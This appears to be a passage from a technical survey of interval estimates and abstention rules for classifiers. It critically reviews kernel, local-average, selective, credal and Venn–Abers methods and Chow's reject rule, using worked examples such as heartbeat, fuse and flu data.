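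Baumann and Schön obtained Γ = 2 for a smooth curve with one input variable, p(x) = 1/(1 + exp(1 − x)), and used it in all their experiments, including those with images. They describe 2 as a conservative estimate, but it is slightly too low as a bound on the squared norm, even for the curve. With a Gaussian kernel of height 1 and length scale 1, any function that takes the curve's values at x = 1, 3, 5 and 7 has a squared norm of at least 2.4. They may have estimated a bound on ‖p‖ instead, in which case Γ should have been 4.

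The mismatch looks worse for handwritten digits. The paper gives a log length scale of 7.5, which is a length scale of about 1,800 if the logarithm is natural. Two images of 784 pixels, each between −1 and 1, are at most 56 apart, so the kernel treats all images as nearly identical. The digit kernel's height is greater than 1, which allows more variation, but even on the more generous reading of that height, Γ = 2 would limit the difference in a class's probability between any two images to about 0.6. The probability of "seven" should be close to 1 for a clear seven and close to 0 for a clear zero. If these settings mean what they appear to mean, the assumption behind the digit intervals is false.

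#### Estimating the bound from data

Tokmak and colleagues replace the guess with an estimate. Their program generates many random functions from the same kernel that match the measurements up to noise, and computes the norm of each. It discards some of the largest norms and uses the largest that remains as the bound. A neural network supplies a second estimate, which can only raise the bound. With confidence at least 1 − κ, the bound is high enough with probability at least 1 − γ. By the condition in their theorem, setting both κ and γ to 0.05 requires 93 random functions. With more measurements, the random functions resemble the true one more closely and the bound becomes tighter.

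The guarantee assumes that the norm of the true function and the norms of the random ones are independent draws from the same distribution. There is no obvious reason for the reward of a real controller to behave like a randomly generated function, and a user cannot check this from the data. The assumption is still easier to work with than a guessed norm, because the estimate changes with the measurements. Tokmak and colleagues tested the estimate on synthetic functions, robot simulations and a real pendulum, and report better safety and performance than with guessed norms. These are all regression problems. Estimating Γ is likely to be harder for a classifier, because class labels give much less information about how steep the probability function is.

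In *Semi-Parametric Uncertainty Bounds for Binary Classification*, Csáji and Tamás (2019) start from different assumptions and propose three kernel-based resampling methods for problems with two classes. Each method produces a region of candidate probability functions that contains the true one with exactly the stated probability, for any number of examples. The region describes the whole function, so a rule that decides about one input would still have to derive an interval from it.

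### Tests on a curve, digits and traffic signs

Baumann and Schön first tried their interval on the curve described above. They drew 150 training inputs in three clusters, at the two ends and near the middle of the range from −6 to 7, and drew a label for each from the true probability. They compared their interval with an earlier deterministic bound, which assumes only that each measurement has a limited error. Since a label of 0 or 1 can differ from the probability by as much as 1, that bound has to allow for the largest possible error in every label. It was far wider than theirs and useless for classification. They also applied a bound on the average risk to single inputs, which is not its intended use, and it gave a risk of a wrong label above 99%.

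A bound that allows a small failure probability is clearly more practical for labels, but the comparison does not show that the interval is valid. Baumann and Schön show only a single draw. Because the true probability is known in this test, they could have repeated the draw thousands of times and counted how often the interval missed that probability.

In the test on handwritten digits, many intervals stayed wide after 10,000 training images. On the first example of each digit in the test set, the classifier was confident and right about some digits, such as zero, one and seven. The average-risk bound would have ruled out answering for any of the ten.

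In the traffic-sign test, using ten times as much training data made the classifier usable for some signs but not others. Baumann and Schön chose ten types of sign at random from a German collection, converted the photographs to greyscale and shrank them to 32 × 32 pixels. After 1,000 training images, the lower end of the interval barely reached 0.5 for the best of the ten test images, sign nine. After 10,000, the classifier also identified signs three and eight confidently and correctly, but the interval for sign two was still so wide that the estimate was useless.

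Each of these tests showed ten images, and neither measured validity, meaning whether the intervals contain the true probability 95% of the time. Validity can't be checked directly because nobody knows the true probability for a photograph. An indirect check would collect many images for which the lower end of the interval exceeds, say, 0.8 and see whether at least 80% of the labels are right. Ten images are too few for that, since even ten correct labels would give a 95% Wilson interval for accuracy that starts at 0.72. The tests do show that the intervals narrow with more data and differ between inputs, which is useful, but the errors in σ and Γ are reasons to doubt their validity.

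### A faster classifier based on local averages

Kernel ridge regression becomes slow as the data grow. The table K has 100 million entries for 10,000 examples, and the time to invert it grows with the cube of n, so ten times the data takes about a thousand times as long. In March 2026, Murali and colleagues proposed a classifier that needs no matrix at all. It uses the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a weighted average that dates from 1964:

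p̂(x) = Σ wᵢcᵢ / κ(x), with κ(x) = Σ wᵢ.

The weight wᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the distance from x to example i. It is zero beyond a chosen radius h, the bandwidth. Most of the tests use the Epanechnikov kernel, which gives an example at distance r within this radius the weight 1 − (r/h)². If every example within the radius had a weight of 1, the estimate would be the share of positive labels among them. The total weight κ(x) takes the place of the number of examples.

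The interval again adds a smoothness term to a label term. The true probability function must satisfy |p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for a known number L, called a Lipschitz constant, which limits how steep the function can be. Every example that contributes lies within h of x, so its probability differs from p(x) by at most Lh, and so does any weighted average of these probabilities. If the examples are also independent draws from one distribution and κ(x) is greater than 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

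|p(x) − p̂(x)| ≤ Lh + 2σ √( ln(√(1 + κ(x))/δ) / κ(x) ).

If the classes are always at least a known distance γ apart, 1/γ replaces L. When κ(x) is 1 or less, a separate formula gives an interval too wide to use. If no examples fall inside the radius, the estimate is undefined and the classifier should abstain.

The wrong value of σ does less harm here because another step of the proof is looser by a factor of √2. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips. With ten examples at x and the settings of the heartbeat study, the printed 95% interval misses the true probability of 1/2 in 2.1% of samples, within the allowed 5%. But with five examples, it misses whenever all five labels agree, which happens in 6.25% of samples. Setting σ to 1/2 would double the label term.

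#### The cost of a wide radius

Adding data shrinks the label term but leaves Lh unchanged. For handwritten digits, Murali and colleagues used L = 0.03 and h = 7.5, so the half-width is at least 0.225 however many images they add. For a test with two types of traffic sign, L = 0.05 and h = 7.5 give a half-width of at least 0.375. Even if every neighbour of a photograph were a stop sign, the lower end of the interval for "stop" could not exceed 0.625.

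A smaller radius reduces Lh but leaves fewer neighbours. Halving the whole margin requires half the radius and, ignoring the logarithm, four times as many neighbours as before. If inputs have d features and the examples are spread evenly, halving the radius divides the number of neighbours by 2ᵈ. The training set must then grow by a factor of 4 × 2ᵈ, which is 8 for one feature and 4,096 for ten. Counting identical inputs requires only a factor of 4. Real images and signals occupy a small part of the space of all possible inputs, so they behave as if they had fewer features, but the intervals still narrow much more slowly than the square-root rule suggests.

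### Flagging doubtful heartbeats

Murali and colleagues tested the classifier on the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia database, which contains about 110,000 labelled heartbeats from 48 half-hour recordings. Each beat belongs to one of five classes, such as normal or ventricular ectopic, and normal beats are by far the most common. They trained on 87,554 beats and tested on another 21,892, describing each beat by the first 100 values of its signal. They also ran a localized version that uses only each beat's nearest neighbours, which it finds with a search tree. The localized version is faster but gives wider intervals.

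| Training beats | Classifier | Accuracy | Time for the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Regular | 86.4% | 0.14 s |
| 1,000 | Kernel ridge | 92.0% | 8.9 s |
| 10,000 | Regular | 93.4% | 1.6 s |
| 10,000 | Kernel ridge | 92.0% | 8,619 s |
| 87,554 | Regular | 96.2% | 16.9 s |
| 87,554 | Localized | 97.8% | 1.7 s |

The kernel ridge classifier took almost a thousand times as long with ten times the data, as expected when running time grows with the cube of the number of examples. The regular classifier needed less than 20 seconds with all 87,554 beats, about 1/500 of the time kernel ridge needed with 10,000. This ratio probably overstates the difference between the methods. The matrix K does not depend on the new input, so a program can factor it once and reuse the result, and a modern computer can factor a matrix of that size in well under a few minutes. For the full training set, though,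 K would have 7.7 billion entries and take up about 61 gigabytes, so a method that doesn't need the matrix does have an advantage. Kernel ridge was more accurate with 1,000 beats and gave narrower intervals on the smaller training sets. For a robot that starts with no data, kernel ridge, the older method, may be better at first.

The more important result for abstention is how well the intervals pick out the wrong labels. Murali and colleagues ranked the test beats by uncertainty and found that the most uncertain 10% contained roughly 40% of the errors. With the regular classifier, a doctor who reviewed these roughly 2,190 beats would find about 330 of the 830 wrong labels, and the error rate among the remaining beats would fall from 3.8% to about 2.5%. Flagging 10% of the beats at random would find only about 10% of the errors, so the ranking is clearly informative. But about 85% of the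 flagged beats had the right label, and most of the errors were not flagged.

Murali and colleagues note that wrong labels tended to have lower estimated probabilities (p̂) as well as wider intervals. The study does not report how many errors the doctor would have found by reviewing the beats with the lowest p̂, an estimate any probabilistic classifier could provide, so it is hard to tell how much the intervals added.

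If beats whose interval reached below 0.5 are also counted as errors, accuracy falls from 96.2% to 84%, so roughly one beat in eight had the right label but an interval that reached below 0.5. Both kinds of error were more common than expected in the rare classes, where the classifier had the fewest neighbours to average over.

#### What the heartbeat intervals assume

The value of L matters as much here as Γ does in the older method. Murali and colleagues obtained L = 0.05 with a rule of thumb that divides an assumed change in probability by the largest distance between two beats. This gives a typical slope across the data set, but L has to bound the steepest slope anywhere. Suppose a probability follows a logistic curve and rises from 0.05 to 0.95 over one unit of distance, in a data set 20 units wide. Its average slope across the data set is about 0.05, but its steepest slope is nearly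 1.5, about 30 times as large.

A simple calculation suggests that L = 0.05 is too low. If the 100 signal values lie between 0 and 1, as is usual for this version of the database, no two beats are more than 10 apart. The probability of "normal" could then differ by at most 0.5 between any two beats. But for a classifier to be right 96% of the time, some beats must be almost certainly normal and others almost certainly not. The smoothness term of 0.0375 is therefore probably far too small for beats near a boundary between classes. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is a heuristic and note that any guaranteed bound on smoothness needs further assumptions.

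The assumption of independent examples is doubtful too, because the beats come from only 48 recordings and beats from the same person resemble each other. If a tenth of the variation came from differences between recordings, the correction for repeated measurements in the previous section would count the 87,554 training beats as about 480 independent ones. The intervals could therefore be much too narrow for a patient who was not in the training data.

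Like the 2024 tests, the study did not measure validity. Murali and colleagues compared the highest estimated probability for each beat with how often the label was right, and found an average gap of 7.5 percentage points, but this tests the estimates over groups of beats, not the intervals. They could have checked the intervals directly on their synthetic data, because they chose its true probability function, but they report only the intervals' average width and the labels' accuracy. The ranking of heartbeats is still useful without valid intervals, since a doctor who reviews the most uncertain 10% only needs the order to be right. However, a rule that answers whenever the interval's lower end passes 0.8 is reliable only if the lower ends are accurate.

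## Intervals from models that disagree

The kernel classifiers in the previous section compute one estimate and put a margin around it. Another method is to keep every model consistent with the data and report the range of their predictions. If all the remaining models put a patient's probability of flu between 0.7 and 0.8, it hardly matters which one the clinic uses. If their predictions range from 0.2 to 0.9, the label depends on an arbitrary choice between models, and the classifier should abstain. The width of the interval depends on which models are candidates at the start and how much evidence it takes to discard one.

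### Answering only where all consistent models agree

Suppose a type of fuse blows whenever the current exceeds a fixed cut-off somewhere between 0 and 10 amps. An engineer who doesn't know the cut-off tests ten fuses at random currents. The highest current at which a fuse holds is 6.1 amps, and the lowest at which one blows is 7.4. Every cut-off between these two values fits all ten results and implies that a fuse will hold at 5 amps and blow at 9, so a program can label those currents with no risk of error. At 7 amps, some of these cut-offs imply that the fuse will blow and others that it will hold, so the interval for the probability of blowing runs from 0 to 1 and the program abstains.

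Tests at n random currents split the range into n + 1 gaps, each covering 1/(n + 1) of it on average. The cut-off is more likely to lie in a long gap than a short one, so the gap around it is about twice the average, or 2/(n + 1), unless the cut-off is very close to one end. If new currents are spread evenly over the range, the program abstains on about 18% of them after 10 tests, 2% after 100 and 0.2% after 1,000, and it never gives a wrong label. Ten times the data makes the gap ten times smaller, because a label without noise rules out every cut-off that contradicts it. A Hoeffding interval needs a hundred times the data for the same improvement.

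El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) showed in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that this rule works for any set of candidate models. A model is consistent if it classifies every training example correctly, and the program answers only where all consistent models agree. If the labels contain no noise and the true model is one of the candidates, it is always consistent, so whenever the consistent models agree, they are correct. No other rule that guarantees zero errors can answer more cases, because where two consistent models disagree, either could be the true one.

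For a finite number M of candidate models, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, coverage is at least

1 − (M ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With M = 100 candidate models, n = 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the program answers at least 92.8% of cases. If it instead picked any one consistent model and always answered, the standard bound on its error rate would be (ln M + ln(1/δ))/n, or 0.8%. Eliminating an error rate of at most 0.8% may therefore mean abstaining on as many as 7.2% of cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed examples in which abstention grows in proportion to M, so no general bound can improve on theirs by more than a constant factor.

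With infinitely many candidates, the rule may never answer. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example with two features, in which a straight line separates the classes and the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other. Any new point on an arc lies slightly beyond the straight line between its nearest training examples, so some line that separates the training examples puts it in the other class. The program therefore has to abstain on every new input, however many training examples it has. The rule does better on most data, even with infinitely many candidates, as in the fuse example. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that abstention shrinks as the data grow when the inputs come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters.

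The program can check whether the separating lines disagree about a new input without listing them all. It adds the input to the training data, first with one label and then with the other, and checks each time whether a straight line still separates the classes. If one does in both cases, the program abstains.

### Keeping models that make a few errors

One wrong label can break the guarantee. Suppose the true cut-off is 7 amps, but a faulty fuse blows at 6.8, and the highest current at which a fuse held is 6.1. Only cut-offs between 6.1 and 6.8 amps fit these results, so the program will wrongly predict that a sound fuse blows at 6.9 amps. A faulty fuse that blew at 3 amps would do less harm, because no cut-off would fit all the results and the engineer would know something was wrong.

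In 2011, El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, extended the method to noisy labels by also keeping models that make some errors. The program finds the lowest share of training errors that any model achieves and keeps every model whose share is higher by at most

4 √( 2(d ln(2en/d) + ln(8/δ)) / n ),

where e is about 2.718 and d measures how flexible the models are (their VC dimension, which is 1 for a single cut-off). With probability at least 1 − δ, the model with the lowest true error rate is among those kept. Wherever they all agree, the program therefore gives the same label as the best model. This is a weaker guarantee than zero errors, since the best model can be wrong too.

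This bound makes a very large allowance for possible noise. For d = 1 and δ = 0.05, the allowance exceeds 1 when there are fewer than about 410 examples, so the program keeps every model and always abstains. With 10,000 examples, it is still 0.23, so even if every fuse had been sound, the program would keep all cut-offs within about 23% of the range on either side of the true one. For a cut-off near the middle, it would abstain on about 45% of currents, compared with 0.02% under the noise-free rule.

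El-Yaniv and Wiener also derived a practical score from the theory, the disbelief index. For each new input, the program finds the model with the lowest training error, then the best model that gives the input the opposite label. The index is the difference between their training error rates. A large index means the data strongly favour the first model's label, but if the index is close to zero, a nearly equally good model gives the other label and the program should abstain.

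They tested the index on six medical data sets, training linear support vector machines (which separate classes with a straight boundary) on 100 examples and averaging over 500 random splits. On five of the six, abstaining on the inputs with the lowest index gave fewer errors at the same coverage than the usual method of abstaining near the boundary, and on the sixth the two methods did equally well. On the Pima diabetes data, the usual method could not get the error rate below 8% however often it abstained, while the new method's error rate fell steadily to zero as it abstained more. With only 100 examples, though, the theoretical rule would have abstained on everything, so the tests support using the index to rank inputs but do not support the guarantee. Finding the model with the fewest errors is also computationally hard, and Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015), in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive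 Selective Classification*, still used an approximation.

### Many priors in place of one

Credal classifiers keep a set of probability distributions, a credal set, instead of a set of yes-or-no rules. Marco Zaffalon introduced the best-known one, the naive credal classifier, in 2001. It extends naive Bayes, which estimates how common each class is and how common each feature value is within each class, then multiplies these shares as if the features were independent within a class:

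P(c | a₁, …, aₖ) ∝ P(c) · P(a₁ | c) · … · P(aₖ | c).

Bayesian estimates of these shares depend on a prior that acts like s imaginary examples. Naive Bayes uses one prior, while the naive credal classifier tries every way of distributing the s examples among classes and feature values and reports the lowest and highest resulting probability of each class. The imprecise Dirichlet model does the same for a single proportion.

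Suppose a clinic has records of 20 patients, ten with flu and ten without. Eight of the flu patients and three of the others had a fever, and seven of the flu patients and four of the others had a cough. A new patient has both symptoms. With s = 1, the prior adds one imaginary patient to the records. If the imaginary patient has both symptoms but not flu, the new patient's probability of flu is 0.75. If the imaginary patient has both symptoms and flu, it is 0.85. These are the lowest and highest probabilities possible, and both are above 0.5, so the classifier can answer "flu" wherever the imaginary patient is placed.

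Now suppose the new patient also has a rash. Only one of the 20 patients the clinic has seen had a rash, and that patient did not have flu.

| Records of rash | Naive Bayes | Naive credal classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Not recorded | 0.78 | 0.75–0.85 |
| One patient without flu | 0.64 | 0–0.83 |
| One patient with flu, one without | 0.78 | 0.63–0.91 |

In the second row, naive Bayes with one imaginary patient added to each count still favours flu, with a probability of 0.64. But that estimate depends on the imaginary flu patient with a rash, since the clinic has no real one. The credal interval shows that other priors could put the probability as low as zero, so the classifier abstains.

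The third row shows that one more observed rash can be enough for an answer. That is very little evidence, but this interval, like the imprecise Dirichlet model's, does not account for sampling error.

The set of priors cannot include every possible prior. In *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (Corani and Antonucci, 2012), the credal set covers different weightings of several Bayesian models. If each model's prior probability could range from 0 to 1, the intervals would never narrow, because a model with a prior probability of zero also has a posterior probability of zero, whatever the data. Corani and Antonucci therefore gave each model a prior probability of at least 0.01. The naive credal classifier avoids the problem by fixing s.

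### Choosing the labels that survive

With two classes, the classifier answers if the interval lies entirely above or below one half. With more classes, it has to compare their intervals. *Credal Model Averaging for classification* (Corani and Mignatti, 2014) describes two criteria for eliminating classes. Under interval dominance, the classifier eliminates a class if another class's lowest probability is higher than its highest. Under maximality, it eliminates a class if another is more probable under every prior in the set. The classifier returns all the remaining classes, so its answer is definite only if one is left.

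Maximality eliminates at least as many classes, because the extremes of two intervals may come from different priors. Suppose the credal set contains the two distributions below and all mixtures of them.

| | Flu | Cold | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prior | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Second prior | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

Interval dominance eliminates "other" but not "cold", because the lowest probability of flu, 0.38, is below the highest probability of a cold, 0.40. But flu is more probable than a cold under both priors, so maximality leaves only flu. Interval dominance uses only the ends of the intervals, while maximality requires a separate calculation for each pair of classes.

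### Accuracy on the flagged cases

If the intervals are useful, ordinary naive Bayes should make more mistakes on the cases where the credal classifier abstains. Corani and Zaffalon (2008), in *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets*, tested this on 18 public data sets. They trained on half of each data set, tested on the other half, and deleted 5% of the feature values at random, repeating the deletion 100 times. The credal classifier used s = 1 and the maximality criterion.

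The credal classifier gave a single label in 91.1% of cases and flagged the rest. Naive Bayes was right in 83.2% of the single-label cases but only 48.4% of the flagged ones, and it was less accurate on the flagged cases in every data set. About half of the labels the credal classifier withheld would have been wrong, compared with only about 15% in the heartbeat study in the previous section. But the credal classifier missed most of naive Bayes's mistakes, since on these average figures the flagged cases contained a little under a quarter of them.

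The heartbeat study did not rule out that naive Bayes's own probabilities could have identified the same cases. Corani and Zaffalon checked this by comparing cases with similar naive Bayes probabilities. In 62% of all cases, naive Bayes gave its chosen label a probability above 90%. The credal classifier flagged 1.5% of these. Naive Bayes was right in only 54% of the flagged cases, compared with 94% of the others. A threshold on naive Bayes's probability could hardly have separated the two groups, so the interval added information. However, the benefit was limited because these flagged cases made up only about 1% of the total.

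The effect is larger when data are scarce. Corani and Zaffalon trained on only 67 examples from the SPECT data set and tested on 200. Whenever naive Bayes gave its label a probability below 75%, the credal classifier abstained, and naive Bayes did no better than guessing on those examples. Corani and Mignatti found something similar when they predicted where marmots dig their burrows in an Alpine valley. They averaged many logistic regression models and varied the prior probability of each. When the predicted class depended on the prior, the standard single-prior average was "almost a random guesser".

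A credal classifier can still give an answer when its interval is narrow and near one half. On an email data set with 1,300 training examples, the classifier gave a single label in about 40% of the cases where naive Bayes's probability was only 50–55%. There was enough data that the choice of prior hardly mattered, even for labels this uncertain.

### Too much caution

Credal classifiers can abstain too often when there are many classes or features. In the flu example, the lower end of the interval fell to zero because no flu patient had a rash. A single zero count has this effect however strongly the other symptoms point to flu. With 50 features instead of three, a zero count for the right class is much more likely. More classes also leave fewer training examples of each. In Corani and Zaffalon's tests, the classifier gave a single label least often on a data set of glass samples with seven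 classes and only about 100 training examples.

A smaller s reduces abstention, but only partly. In the flu example without the rash, raising s from 1 to 2 would widen the interval from 0.75–0.85 to 0.69–0.86. But when a count is zero, the lower end of the interval is zero for any positive s. Maximality also reduces abstention, though only when there are more than two classes.

Even when the classifier cannot identify a single class, it can often narrow down the options. On the data sets with more than two classes, which had 8.8 classes on average, the credal classifier returned an average of 2.6 in these cases. A doctor who has two or three possible diagnoses instead of nine can choose a test that distinguishes between them. But the shorter list contained the true class only 84% of the time, so a test that considered only the listed classes would miss the right one in about one case in six.

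Missing values make the credal classifier more cautious. A patient's record may lack a test result because a nurse forgot to enter it, or because the doctor ordered the test only for certain patients. If nobody knows the reason, the classifier can consider every possible value. When Corani and Zaffalon used this setting on the data with 5% of the values missing at random, the share of cases with a single label fell from 91% to 33%. Naive Bayes was right in 74% of the cases where the classifier now abstained, so most of the abstentions were unnecessary.

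They also constructed an example in which the caution was justified. They predicted the party of members of the US Congress from three of their votes, after deleting two of those votes from many Republican or Democratic records, differently in the training and test data. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data for testing, estimated naive Bayes's accuracy at 88%, but it was 71% on the test data. The cautious classifier gave a single label in 55% of the test cases and was right in 99% of them. On the rest, naive Bayes was right only 37% of the time. They deliberately designed the example to cause trouble, but it shows that testing on held-out training data can miss this kind of failure.

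Specific knowledge about the data reduces unnecessary abstention. On one data set with a higher rate of missing values, the cautious classifier gave a single label in 1.2% of cases. This rose to 10.2% when Corani and Zaffalon kept only 14 features, and to 58.5% when they also assumed that values for half of these were missing at random. In a data set on eucalyptus trees, 35 cases lacked a rating of the tree's vigour, and the classifier returned all five classes for each. When Corani and Zaffalon limited the missing rating to five possible values instead of seven, the classifier gave a single correct label for 32 of them.

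*Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) applies credal sets to neural networks. The method trains several networks from different random starting points and treats every mixture of their predictions as possible. If the total uncertainty is too high, it abstains and reports whether the cause is mainly epistemic or aleatoric. Otherwise, it returns a set of labels meant to contain the right one with high probability. This guarantee assumes that the true distribution is among the mixtures, which may not be true if all the networks have learned the same mistake.

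The number of possible partial answers is also a problem for neural networks. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) develops a network that assigns belief to sets of classes as well as to single classes, and measures epistemic uncertainty by the width of the resulting credal set. Ten classes can form 1,013 sets of two or more, so the network uses only a small selection of them, such as 20.

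### Refitting the calibration with each possible label

Venn–Abers prediction produces an interval from only two fits. It starts from a trained classifier that gives each input a score, such as an estimated probability of flu. The scores may be too high or too low, and the usual remedy is calibration, which corrects the scores by comparing them with the true labels on held-out cases. One common method, isotonic regression, fits a step function that never decreases, so a higher score never gets a lower probability.

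The calibration would ideally include the new case as well, but its label is unknown. Venn–Abers prediction therefore tries both labels, as Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Calibrated Explanations*, describe:

1. Add the new case to the held-out cases with the label "not flu", fit the step function, and read off the new case's probability, p₀.
2. Repeat this with the label "flu" to get p₁.
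3. Report the interval from p₀ to p₁. If the user needs a single number, report p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁).

If all 10 held-out cases have the same score as the new one and 7 of them had flu, p₀ is 7/11 and p₁ is 8/11, so the interval runs from 0.64 to 0.73. The imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 1 gives the same interval. The single number is 8/12, or 0.67, the same as the estimate with one imaginary example added per class. With 70 of 100, the interval runs from 0.693 to 0.703.

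The interval can miss the true probability, although Löfström and colleagues argue that it must contain it because one of the two labels must be correct. The imprecise Dirichlet model gives the same interval in this simple case, and that interval often misses the true probability. The guarantee is about calibration. If someone could always pick whichever of p₀ and p₁ matched the true label, the chosen probabilities would be correct on average, so about 70% of the cases with a chosen probability of 0.7 would be positive. This holds when the held-out cases and the new one come from the same population. The guarantee is useful, but it applies to groups of cases and does not make the interval valid for a single input.

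A Venn–Abers interval can also be narrow when the training data contains no similar inputs, because the interval depends on the new input only through its score. Two patients with the same score get the same interval, even if one has a common set of symptoms and the other has a combination that never occurred in the training data. The naive credal classifier can give these patients different intervals because it uses the counts behind the score.

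## Rules for turning an interval into an answer or an abstention

If three out of three similar patients had flu, the estimated probability for the next one is 1, and the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.44 to 1. Whether the clinic should report flu depends on how bad a wrong label would be and on what happens to the patient if the program gives no label. In the 1950s, C. K. Chow worked out the best decision when the probability is known exactly, and rules that use an interval are for cases where it is only estimated.

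### Chow's rule

Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, studied machines that read printed characters, which bad printing or noise in the machine could distort. He gave each outcome a cost and looked for the decisions with the lowest expected cost. In the simplest version, a correct label costs nothing, an error costs 1 and an abstention costs c. If the most probable label has probability p, giving that label has an expected cost of 1 − p, and any other label would cost at least as much. Abstaining costs c. The program should therefore answer when 1 − p ≤ c, which means

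p ≥ 1 − c.

Researchers usually cite Chow's 1970 paper for this rule, though *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to 1957. If c, the ratio of the penalty for abstaining to the penalty for an error, is 0.2, the program answers when the highest class probability is at least 0.8. With two classes, the highest probability is never below 0.5, so abstaining is never worthwhile if c is above 0.5. With ten classes, it can be as low as 0.1, so abstaining can be better than guessing even if c is 0.8.

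The rule only requires knowing whether the probability is above or below the threshold. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that with c = 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Their method for two classes trains two classifiers instead of estimating probabilities. The first has a penalty for false positives four times that for false negatives, so ideally it predicts "positive" only when the probability of the positive class is above 0.8. The second has the penalties reversed, so ideally it predicts "negative" only when that probability is below 0.2. The program answers when the first predicts "positive" or the second predicts "negative", and otherwise abstains.

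Chow's later paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), shows that the error rate can be calculated from how often the program abstains at each threshold. Suppose that raising the threshold c from 0.10 to 0.12 reduces abstentions from 20% to 15% of cases. The extra 5% that the program now answers have error probabilities between 0.10 and 0.12, so they add errors on 0.5% to 0.6% of all cases. This calculation requires accurate probabilities but no labelled test cases. If only 70% of the extra answers are right, they add errors on 1.5% of all cases.

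The penalty for abstaining can be hard to specify. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) describe an alternative in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. The user sets a limit on selective risk (the error rate among answered cases), and the program answers as many cases as it can within that limit. The best strategy is again to answer when the top probability is above a threshold, with random choices for cases exactly at the threshold. Because the limit applies to the average, individual patients can face a higher risk. For example, if half of the patients have an error probability of 1% and the other half 9%, a program with a 5% limit can answer all of them.

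### When the probability is an estimate

Chow's rule can fail badly when the program uses an estimated share as if it were the true probability. Suppose that 60% of patients with a certain set of answers have flu, and that the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for abstaining. The program should abstain, because "flu" would be wrong 40% of the time. But if it has seen only three such patients, there is a 28% chance that all three had the same diagnosis. The program then estimates that diagnosis's probability as 1 and answers. These answers are wrong about 45% of the time, because sometimes none of the three patients had flu.

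In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) note that Chow proved his rule optimal only when the probabilities are known exactly. In their example, the program overestimates the probability of one class and underestimates that of the other where the two overlap. A single threshold then accepts too many cases of one class and too few of the other, and adjusting it can't fix both problems. They propose a separate threshold for each class. On 5,820 test pixels from optical and radar images of English farmland, with five classes such as carrots and bare soil, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at abstention rates up to 20%. The comparison favours their method because they chose the thresholds on the same test pixels, and separate thresholds can always match a single one by being set equal. Separate thresholds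 also correct only errors shared by a whole class, and don't help with an input that has few examples near it.

A Bayesian estimate is less vulnerable. With a prior that treats all probabilities as equally plausible, three flu cases out of three give an average probability of 0.8 instead of 1. If the prior is right, using this average in Chow's rule gives the lowest expected loss for the next patient, and the spread around the average doesn't matter. This is a good reason not to use intervals, but the prior may be wrong, and with only three examples it has a large effect on the average.

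The spread also matters when the same situation recurs. Suppose the probability of flu is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1.0, and the clinic reports flu for the next 1,000 such patients. It expects 200 errors, but will make either about 400 or none. If it knew the probability was 0.8, it would make about 200. Chow's rule treats these two situations the same, although a clinic that can tolerate 200 errors but not 400 has reason to treat them differently.

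### A limit on the width or on the lower end

The simplest rule is to abstain whenever the interval is wider than a set limit. With Hoeffding's interval, whose width depends only on the number of examples, this amounts to waiting for a fixed number of similar patients. A limit of 0.2 on the total width at δ = 0.05 requires 185 patients, whether all or only half had flu. The margins of the kernel classifiers in the robot and heartbeat studies depend on where the training examples lie and not on their labels. A program could therefore apply a width limit before choosing a label. Hendrickx and colleagues call this kind of filter a separated rejector. It is easy to add to an existing classifier, but it doesn't use the classifier's output.

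The lower-bound rule is to answer only if the lower end of the interval for the chosen label is above a threshold. Setting the threshold at 1 − c extends Chow's rule to intervals, because the classifier then answers only when every probability in the interval would justify answering. Baumann and Schön want their robot to run an experiment when the estimate is "too low or too uncertain", and a lower end below the threshold can result from either. In their pendulum study, a higher threshold makes wrong labels rarer but requires more experiments.

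If the intervals are valid, the rule limits how often the program answers when it should abstain. When no label's true probability reaches the threshold, the program can answer only if the lower end of some label's interval lies above that label's true probability, so that the interval fails to contain it. With two classes and a failure probability of 0.05, this happens at most 5% of the time.

The guarantee applies to each input separately, so it doesn't limit the share of answers that should have been abstentions. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of patient, and 900 are too ambiguous to label. The program may still answer for up to 45 of those 900. If it has enough data to answer for only 50 of the 100 clear kinds, nearly half of the kinds it answers for could be ones where it should have abstained. Testing on held-out cases can reveal this problem, which the interval formula alone doesn't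 show.

The program needs more examples to give an answer when the share of patients who had flu is only slightly above the threshold. For a threshold of 0.8 and a 95% Wilson interval, 16 patients are enough if all of them had flu, but it takes about 62 if 90% did and about 246 if 85% did. If the share is below 80%, more data will normally confirm that the program should abstain.

Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, reach a version of the lower-bound rule through a statistical test. They assume that the program should abstain unless the data show that the error probability is at most c. With the same local-average estimator as the heartbeat study, the program answers if

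(1 − p̂) + zτ ≤ c,

where p̂ is the estimated probability of the chosen label, τ is its estimated standard error and z sets how cautious the test is. Rearranging gives p̂ − zτ ≥ 1 − c, so p̂ − zτ serves as the lower end of an interval. But they estimate τ from p̂(1 − p̂), which is zero when all the neighbours have the same label. The margin then vanishes even if there are only three neighbours, just as it does in the Wald interval.

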